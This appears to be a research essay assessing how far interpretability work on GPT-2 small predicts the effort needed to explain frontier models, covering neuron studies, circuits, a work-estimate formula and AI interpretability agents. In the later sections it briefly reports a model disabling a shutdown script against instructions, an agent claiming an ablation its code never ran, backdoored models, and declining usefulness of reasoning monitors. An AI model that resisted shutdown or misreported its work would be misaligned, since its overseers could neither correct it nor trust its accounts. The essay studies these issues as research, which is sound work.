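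| Parameters used per token | Weights involved in one step | 260 | Leaves out experts that are idle on that token |
| Neurons | Units in the MLPs | 1,300 | Includes many that are trivial or never active |
| Neurons run per token | Units involved in one step | 30 | Covers one token, not the whole model |
| Neurons needed per token | Units required to keep the loss low | 4 to 38 | Relies on trends from much smaller models |
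| Attention heads | Parts that move information | 27 | Leaves out the MLPs |
| Width | Size of the residual stream | 9 | Features may grow much faster than width |
| Layers | Steps in the computation | 5 | Assumes that a wider layer is no harder |
| Pairs of neurons | Possible interactions | 1.6 million | Most pairs probably don't matter |
| Features | Properties the model represents | 440, as a guess | Depends on the dictionary and on how rare a feature may be |
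| Knowledge | Facts the model can store | 8,000 | Measures capacity, and a lookup table may be enough |
| Description length | Bits in the shortest adequate explanation | Unknown | No general way to calculate it, and short explanations can be hard to find |
| Range of text | Inputs the explanation must cover | Depends on the text chosen | No agreed unit |

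## Whether GPT-2 small resembles larger models

The third premise of the yardstick argument is that larger models are built and behave in roughly the same way as GPT-2 small. Larger models may be even harder to explain than the difference in size suggests if they contain kinds of mechanism that GPT-2 small lacks, but they may be easier if GPT-2 small is unusually hard to read.

### A design from 2019

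GPT-2 small and most newer language models share a basic plan, in which attention heads and MLPs add their results to a residual stream. A comparison with Qwen3-32B, an open model that Alibaba released in 2025, shows that many details have changed.

| | GPT-2 small | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position | A learned vector for each of 1,024 positions | A rotation of each query and key |
| Neurons | GELU, with one set of reading weights | Gated, with two sets of reading weights |
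| Attention biases | Yes | No |
| Token table | One for both input and output | Separate tables |
| Training text | Roughly 10 billion tokens | About 36 trillion tokens |
| Later training | None | Reasoning and following instructions |

Some of what researchers have learned about GPT-2 small therefore can't carry over directly. The layer-0 project found about 60 columns that matter in GPT-2 small's position table, but Qwen3-32B has no position table. GPT-2 small's attention sink depends largely on that table and on the query biases. Meta's Llama 2 has neither, yet it also gives the first token much of its attention, so its mechanism must be at least partly different.

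The neurons differ too. A gated neuron of the kind in Qwen3-32B, called SwiGLU, calculates

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the residual stream, g and u are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a function much like GELU. The first factor acts as a gate. When it is close to zero, the neuron does almost nothing. When it is large, the second factor can be positive or negative, so the neuron can push strongly in either of two opposite directions. Cammarata calls these the neuron's two poles and studies them separately. GELU never goes below about −0.17, so a neuron in GPT-2 small has, in effect, only one pole.

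### What GPT-2 small lacks

Newer models can do things that GPT-2 small can't, and some of these abilities may depend on mechanisms it doesn't have. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at each point in its processing. They found a small set of internal representations that the model can report, control and use for flexible reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing.

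The circuits traced in GPT-2 small look more like the automatic kind. For example, its circuit for comparing years still predicts a later year when the sentence requires an earlier one. If flexible reasoning depends on separate mechanisms, researchers could understand GPT-2 small perfectly and still know little about how those mechanisms work.

GPT-2 small also never had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This would matter less if later training mostly reused existing parts of the model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared models' neurons before and after fine-tuning. Some of the fine-tuned models had backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. The paper concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that the neurons acquired in the original training. This is encouraging,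 but making a frontier assistant takes far more training than implanting one behaviour, and may change the model much more.

### The case that newer neurons are readable

Recent work on neurons is the strongest reason to think GPT-2 small makes larger models look harder to reverse engineer than they are. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which is about 260 times the size of GPT-2 small, that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. In 2023, researchers could interpret only a small percentage of the neurons in GPT-2 XL.

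According to Cammarata, a neuron starts by detecting one thing and extends to related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was reasonable, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on which activations count and how one groups them. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, is also weakly active for other voyages and for steam engines. If weak activations count, someone has to decide whether the neuron has one function or several. Cammarata doesn't think a single score matters much and included one because early readers wanted a rough number. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the figure.

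Even if the estimate is right, a large model still has many unexplained parts. Qwen3-32B has 1.6 million neurons and so 3.3 million poles. If 2% of these are not understood, that leaves about 65,000, which is more than the number of neurons in GPT-2 small. A larger model may therefore have more unexplained parts even if its typical part is easier to understand.

### Testing the descriptions

In Goodfire's companion study, Tigges and colleagues tested the claim more formally on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They found that most of the weak activations could be removed with little harm to the model. They also sorted the cases in which each neuron was active by the circuits it was part of, and found that most neurons had either a single role or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

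They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, which they tested in several ways:

- A language model used the description to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- Activity simulated from the description undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be undone, when the neuron was strongly active.
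- Text written from the description activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These results are much better than those of the 2023 descriptions, and the last one is particularly convincing because it required the description to work on text that nobody had used to write it. But 95% accuracy is less impressive for a neuron that is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in 100, and the language model is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron is active. Out of 10,000 passages, the model would correctly pick out 95 and wrongly pick out 495, so only 16% of its positive answers would be right.

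The simulation result has limits too. It concerns strong activations, though Tigges and colleagues found that these have most of the effect, and the 73% is a share of the recoverable damage, not of all the damage. The neurons were also tested one at a time. Replacing every neuron with its description would combine the errors, and doing this with the transcoder features of even one layer of Pythia 160M gave poor results. The study is good evidence that neurons can be described, but it does not yet explain the model.

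testingthewaters questions the choice of text and also points out that outsiders can't tell whether the methods work on commercial models with unpublished designs, but expects at least some of the methods to transfer.

### One contribution at a time

In the first part of their work, Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the output, whereas most studies of neurons look at what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in passages about the Gospel writer and also in passages about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The neuron seems to mix two unrelated subjects if it is judged by the texts that activate it, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases.

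They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output would mean roughly the same thing in most other layers, which would make it easier to follow information through a model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. This is a promising lead on factual recall, which nobody has fully traced in GPT-2 small.

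A neuron could contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another without ever contributing both at once, so the 1% figure doesn't mean that the other 99% of neurons each contribute only one concept. Someone who knows that a neuron adds "John" must still find out when it does so, and the automated description of that neuron's activity doesn't mention John.

Other work suggests that a neuron is not always the smallest useful unit, and that even a neuron with one main function may be easier to understand in parts. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) developed ROTATE, a method that splits a neuron's weights into several directions without running the model on any text. It looks for directions that promote or suppress a few words much more strongly than the rest of the vocabulary. The method recovered interpretable directions from neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it.

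### Experts that receive sorted text

Mixture-of-experts models might be easier to interpret than GPT-2 small because of their design. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) compared the neurons in experts with those in ordinary MLPs using sparse probing, which tests how well a simple classifier can detect a concept from only a few neurons. If one neuron is enough, that neuron probably represents mostly that concept. Across twelve models, neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic, and the difference grew as the router used a smaller share of the experts.

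Some of this difference may come from how the router sorts the text rather than from the neurons themselves, as inneratom-ai's clustering test suggested for two such models.

Routing still helps someone trying to explain the whole model, because the neurons don't process the tokens that the router sends elsewhere. But GPT-2 small has no router, so researchers can't learn from it how a router determines where to send each token.

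### Readable neurons with unreadable connections

*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests that the neurons may be readable while the residual stream is not. The stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, so information there needs more compression. Linsefors argues that overlapping features in both places would cause too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worthwhile. One method of dividing a model's weights into components also produced fewer active components in the MLPs than there were neurons. One would expect more if the MLPs represented more features than they have neurons.

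If Linsefors is right, labels for the neurons would leave the connections between them hard to read. The study of interference weights on the Transformer Circuits Thread contains an example. One feature in its one-layer model is easy to label, because it is strongly active only on tokens that start a new line. But its largest positive direct weights are from position in the text, which wrongly suggests that it responds mostly to position. Position also affects the feature through the attention heads, and the two effects add up to roughly a constant. The connection from the new-line token is hard to pick out among many weak ones.

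Labels also don't show how a model combines its parts to do something complicated. Circuits built from neurons partly show this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons gave circuits as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features, and that a circuit could need only about 100 neurons. The paper also traced a task in which the model has to work out which state a city is in before it can name the state's capital. This is more complicated than what GPT-2 small's best-known circuits do, but still very simple compared with writing a long program or a proof.

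### Trying the new methods on GPT-2 small

The main results of the 2026 neuron studies come from Qwen3, Llama and Gemma models. The smallest of the 23 models that inneratom-ai tested has 270 million parameters, about twice as many as GPT-2 small. For the November 2026 work on GPT-2, nuppal chose transcoders over neurons, reasoning that individual neurons respond to many unrelated concepts.

A change in methods confounds the comparison between old and new models. The low scores from 2023 came from GPT-2 XL and an early automated labeller, while the high ones come from newer models and AI agents that can run experiments. The higher scores may reflect more readable neurons or better methods of reading them.

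Running Goodfire's tests unchanged on GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons would help separate these explanations. If the descriptions worked about as well as they did for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, old tools would account for much of the mystery of GPT-2 small's later MLPs, and the slow progress in explaining it would be weak evidence of how hard any model is to explain. If they worked much worse, GPT-2 small would be unusually hard to explain for its size, and so an unfair yardstick for newer models. Either result would weaken the yardstick argument, but neither would show that anyone can explain a complete model.

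### Size and readability in vision models

Image-recognition networks offer a more direct test of whether size makes individual parts harder to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) collected more than 130,000 human responses about 767 units in nine models. People saw images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then judged which of two new images would activate it more. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand. None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was then almost ten years old, and the newest ones appeared harder.

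Cammarata recently returned to GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions covering a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly interpretable. A smaller network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

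The two studies disagree about whether newer designs help, perhaps because they tested different designs and judged readability differently. But both found large differences between designs, and neither found that size alone made individual neurons harder to read. If the same is true of language models, GPT-2 small's design could affect the readability of its neurons more than its size does. A larger model would still have more neurons to label, as the example of the cars suggests.

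### Circuits that recur at other sizes

The evidence that mechanisms carry over to larger models is better for attention heads than for neurons. Induction and successor heads recur in models of many sizes, and researchers have also found whole circuits in more than one model. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) showed that GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing the right name also exists in GPT-2 medium, a model nearly three times as large. About 78% of the heads in that circuit also appeared in the circuit for a different task, naming the colour of an object in a list.

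*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed several circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Models of all these sizes tended to use the same kinds of component and the same overall algorithms. Even when different heads took over a job during training, the algorithm usually stayed the same. This is good evidence that lessons from one small model can guide work on others.

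But the larger models tended to have larger circuits, so even a researcher who knows the algorithm in advance still has to find which parts carry it out. The tasks also had to be simple enough for a 70-million-parameter model to do at least partly, so they can't show whether the mechanisms behind a frontier model's more advanced abilities have anything in common with those of GPT-2 small.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a much larger model, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, answers multiple-choice questions. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. They focused on a narrow part of the task, getting from the text of the correct answer to its letter. The usual methods, including activation patching, still worked and led to a small set of heads and MLPs.

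Explaining what those parts did was harder. Some heads attended to the letter of the right answer, apparently by tracking its place in the list, such as second or third. This explanation worked fairly well with the labels A, B, C and D, but replacing them with random letters showed that it was only partly right. Research on GPT-2 small has often ended the same way, with the important heads identified but their computation only partly understood.

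### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Anthropic applied a more ambitious method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its researchers first replaced the MLPs with transcoders. For a single prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, which shows how the active features affect one another and the output. The strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s → t) is the direct connection between the two features on that prompt. If a feature for Texas has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it contributes 1.5 to that feature's input. The researchers removed the weakest arrows, grouped related features by hand, and tested the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model.

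*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, first activated features for Texas and then used them to reach "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". In another case, the model chose a rhyming word before starting the line that would end with it. The method revealed, in a much more capable model, kinds of computation that nobody had traced in GPT-2 small.

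The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they thought that even in those cases they had captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Insight into a quarter of the prompts is therefore very far from an understanding of a quarter of the model. The share also depends on which prompts the researchers chose and what they found satisfying.

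The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information the heads move but not why the heads attend where they do. That is also still unknown for many heads in GPT-2 small. In this respect GPT-2 small has been fairly representative of the larger model, even though the larger model performs tasks that GPT-2 small cannot.

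## What the rate of progress implies for frontier models

The premises of the yardstick argument fit into one formula for the work of completely explaining a frontier model:

work = (E / s) × R^β / G

E is the effort researchers have put into explaining GPT-2 small, and s is the share of the model they have explained, so explaining all of it at the same rate would take E/s. R is the frontier model's number of parameters divided by GPT-2 small's, and the exponent β sets how fast the work grows with size. Better methods and automation divide the work people have to do by G.

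### Three sets of inputs

If the frontier model is Kimi K2.6, R is about 8,000. The other inputs are much less certain. Researchers have spent somewhere between 3 and 180 person-years explaining parts of GPT-2 small, with 36 as a middle guess.

How much of GPT-2 small has been explained depends on what counts as an explanation. Its attention heads contain 23% of its parameters, and every head has at least a rough label. The 31 heads in the best-known circuits contain about 5%. Only head 10.7 has an explanation that researchers have measured on ordinary text, and it covers 77% of that head, or about 0.1% of the model.

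The value of β depends on what the work grows in proportion to. K2.6 has 8,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small and five times as many layers. If the work grows with the number of layers, β is 0.18, because 8,000 to the power of 0.18 is about 5. If it grows with the number of attention heads, β is 0.37. The rough guess at the number of features gives 0.68, and the number of parameters gives 1.

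If people still have to do a share h of the work and machines do the rest, G can't exceed 1/h, however fast the machines are. The scenarios below assume that people do a hundredth of the work, a tenth, or all of it.

| Input | Optimistic | Middling | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort so far (E) | 3 person-years | 36 person-years | 180 person-years |
| Share explained (s) | 23% | 5% | 0.1% |
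| Exponent (β) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gain (G) | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Work for K2.6 | 9 months for one person | 6,400 person-years | 1.4 billion person-years |

Neither extreme is believable. The optimistic inputs imply that one person with current tools could finish GPT-2 small in about seven weeks. The pessimistic inputs combine 180 person-years of work with a share that includes only one head, so they count the effort spent on the other heads but not what researchers learned about them. If three people spent half a year on head 10.7, a consistent calculation would use 1.5 person-years for E. That change alone lowers the result from 1.4 billion to 12 million.

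Changing one input at a time, and leaving the others at their middling values, shows which of them matters most.

| Input changed | Work with the optimistic value (person-years) | Work with the pessimistic value (person-years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort so far | 540 | 32,000 | 60 |
| Gain | 640 | 64,000 | 100 |
| Share explained | 1,400 | 320,000 | 230 |
| Exponent | 430 | 580,000 | 1,300 |

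The exponent moves the answer most. If the work grew with the number of possible pairs of neurons, β would be about 1.6 and the middling estimate would rise to 115 million person-years. Studying GPT-2 small alone can't settle this, because the exponent describes how models of different sizes compare. Researchers would have to explain two language models to the same standard and calculate

β = ln(W₂ / W₁) / ln(P₂ / P₁)

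where W is the work each model took and P its number of parameters. If a model with 10 million parameters took one person-year and one with 100 million took four, β would be 0.6. Three or more models would give a more reliable figure.

The share explained has a smaller effect within the range in the table, but it could be as low as zero. Leo Gao says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest metrics, and in that case the formula gives no estimate.

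If 200 researchers worked full-time, the middle estimate would take them 32 years. Moonshot AI released K2.6's successor within about five months, so the explanation would be decades out of date by the time it was finished unless most of it carried over to newer models.

### Why the rate may not hold

Dividing E by s assumes that every part of GPT-2 small takes the same amount of work. But some of the effort went into inventing methods that later projects can reuse. If 24 of the 36 person-years went into methods and the other 12 into explaining 5% of the model, explaining the rest at the same rate would take another 228, for a total of 264 person-years instead of 720.

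The unexplained parts of GPT-2 small could also be harder to explain. Researchers mostly chose tasks with one right answer and attention heads with large effects, and they have explained little of the MLPs. If the remaining parts take ten times as much work as the parts already explained, GPT-2 small would need about 6,900 person-years.

Progress may also come in jumps. According to Cammarata, OpenAI's 2023 labelling project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. At that rate, covering every neuron would take about 60 such projects. In 2026, Cammarata's audits of a newer model found that roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main function. The figures come from different models and tests, but anyone extrapolating from the 2023 result would have badly underestimated what labelling could achieve three years later.

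The share that a single explanation accounts for can depend on how it is measured. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one sceptic guessed that "they do induction" might be less than 1% of an explanation of induction heads, but that replacing the heads with a program that only does induction might recover 10–20% of the loss. For head 10.7, Nanda gave the familiar figure of 77%, but only 30–40% for a more specific explanation. Changing the measure can therefore change E/s tenfold with no gain in understanding.

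### What AI agents add

Labelling a model's features has become much cheaper. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, calculated that labelling 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

Most of the saving came from cheaper scoring. With Claude, writing a million labels cost $3,400, but scoring them by simulating the activity on every token cost $96,000. EleutherAI's method, which showed the model a mixture of passages and asked which ones fitted the label, cost about $2,500.

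A full set of labels for a large model's features is affordable if the labeling is automated. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that autoencoders for the larger Llama 3.1 models could easily have hundreds of millions of features, if not billions. At EleutherAI's prices for automated labeling, a billion labels would cost between $0.9 million and $5.7 million. People taking ten minutes per label would need about 80,000 working years to write that many.

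But many cheap labels are poor. When EleutherAI had a language model write new sentences from the labels, the sentences for a significant fraction of the labels didn't activate the feature. Some features can't be explained at all by the text that activates them. One feature in a Pythia model was active on various function words and punctuation marks, but its effect was to make words such as "she" and "her" more likely. A test that checks only when a feature is active would give a low score to the correct explanation of this feature.

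Agents that design their own experiments might do better. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, gave ten agents a concept, such as Portuguese text, and asked them to find the best feature for it among the 131,072 in a dictionary for Gemma 2. The agents wrote their own test passages and saw which features each one activated. The best agent was nearly as good as the expert reference at finding features that were active for the right concept and inactive for similar ones, scoring 92.9 against 98.9.

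Agents did much worse when the feature had to change what the model wrote. The researchers added each chosen feature's direction to the model's activations and had another model judge whether the output moved towards the concept. The best agent scored 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the reference. Agents often designed a sensible experiment and then misread the result. Agents with greater general ability did better, and the test did not include GPT-6 Astra, so stronger models may already score higher. But finding a feature for a known concept is much easier than working out what an unknown feature does.

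*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* tested that second skill on 84 circuits with known functions. The best model chose the right label for 79% of the components, but it had only five labels to choose from, and always picking the most common one would have scored 44%. The circuits were also tiny, averaging about two components. If an agent had a 79% chance of being right about each of the 26 heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for names, independently of the others, it would get all of them right 0.2% of the time.

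GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without errors, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a real arithmetic circuit in Llama 3, Claude correctly explained eight of ten components.

Giving an agent more freedom to investigate doesn't always improve its results. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, an agent that made about 14 tool calls per component did no better overall than a model that received a fixed set of results and answered once. The agent did find what may be a human error. Researchers had labelled a head in Pythia-160M as a previous token head, but on ordinary text it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

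*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses one agent to test competing explanations of a feature with specially written prompts and another to search for new features to explain.

Checking results makes up a growing share of the work left to people. According to *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, the bottleneck shifted in 2025 from running experiments to trusting the agents' results. The talk describes cases where an agent claimed to have done an ablation that its code didn't contain. If people have to check a tenth of the work themselves, G won't rise above 10 even if labels are free.

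No published project appears to have set AI agents to explain all of GPT-2 small. *MechRL* comes closest on this model, but it finds circuits only for chosen behaviours. A serious attempt on the whole model would give the first direct measurement of G.

### Is complete understanding the wrong goal?

Some critics think no amount of work would produce the explanation people want. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers that neural networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of weakly connected parts, and that scientists usually study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and a summary short enough for a person to keep in mind would have to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. If a paragraph could fully describe a model, developers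 could presumably have built a much smaller model.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also see the field's record as a series of disappointments. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that a model relies on, but a 2020 study found that they barely changed when some of the model's layers were random. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished in another dataset. The Chinchilla study took months of intensive work to explain part of one narrow task. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, which they have used to make models more honest and harder to attack.

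Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on those. A researcher can indeed run GPT-2 small on the same sentence a thousand times, read every number in it and change any of them, which no biologist can do with a brain. But people designed the training process, not the program it produced, so having built the network doesn't tell them how it works.

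Asking for a one-paragraph summary is too strict, since engineers can understand large programs they couldn't recite. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because any explanation that compresses a model may leave some of those cases out.

### Is partial understanding enough for safety?

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind agree that near-complete reverse engineering is far out of reach, but they don't think safety depends on it. In one of their investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The team investigated by reading the model's written reasoning, without needing to look at its activations. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown did, the model always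 complied.

Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarises the hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps. On this view, slow progress on GPT-2 small matters little, because useful results don't require a complete explanation.

One objection is that this approach rewards the wrong research. According to *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, interpretability methods have to compete on practical tasks with methods that take fewer resources and never look inside the model. Researchers then keep the methods that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model.

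A more serious problem is that the missing concepts may be the ones that matter. In the 2023 dialogue, Nanda thought that ruling out deception by listing a model's features would require finding something like 99.9% of them. Gao adds that people who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it is about to stop working. Reading a model's reasoning is one such method, and Lindsey notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Partial understanding is clearly enough to find and fix some problems, but it gives much less assurance that no others remain.

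### Should researchers finish small models first?

ARC and Gao instead conclude from the slow progress that researchers need to explain small models properly before they can expect to explain large ones. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao expects rigorous work on small models to reveal recurring patterns that researchers could use to make their methods more efficient. Even a method that can't be used on frontier models, such as sparse training, would then be useful, because it lets researchers start with few assumptions about what they will find.

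G in the formula would grow with every model that researchers finished. GPT-2 small and K2.6 are about four tenfold steps apart in size. If β is 0.5, each step multiplies the work by 3.2. But if the lessons from each model cut the work on the next one by a factor of three, K2.6 would take only about a quarter more work than GPT-2 small.

No one has demonstrated gains like these, and ARC's own attempt stalled at 432 parameters. Fully reverse engineering small models also wouldn't answer the objection that no person could keep all the detail of a frontier model in mind. ARC hopes that an algorithm could use the explanation instead.

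Teams that want results within a few years, such as Google DeepMind's, may also be unwilling to wait until small models are finished. But finishing them first would show how the work grows with model size, which affects the estimate more than any other input. Researchers would also find out fairly early if the plan was failing.

### Were the methods at fault?

Cammarata thinks the outlook is much better than the record suggests, because researchers used weak tools and misread some of the early evidence. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found the original example of superposition, a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from that combination. Cammarata now says that none do, and knows of no other published example of such a circuit.

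Weak tools also made language models seem more confusing than they are. According to one tool, a neuron for the Titanic had several unrelated functions. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next, which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

If Cammarata is right, progress on GPT-2 small has been slow for years more because of the tools than because the task is difficult, and E/s is far too high. Cammarata also wants AI agents to run many experiments directly on neurons and circuits, which would increase G.

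But a neuron can have one main function and still be mostly unexplained. In the 2023 dialogue, Nanda mentioned a neuron that activates on French text. A sceptic replied that a model may have many such neurons, and they can't all be doing the same thing. The difference between the neuron's real activity and the activity predicted from the label "French" might contain much of what the model uses the neuron for.

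Finding that 90% of neuron poles have one main job therefore doesn't mean s is 0.9. Goodfire's simulation tests on single neurons begin to address this, but only replacing all of a language model's neurons with predictions from their labels would show how much of its performance depends on what the labels leave out.
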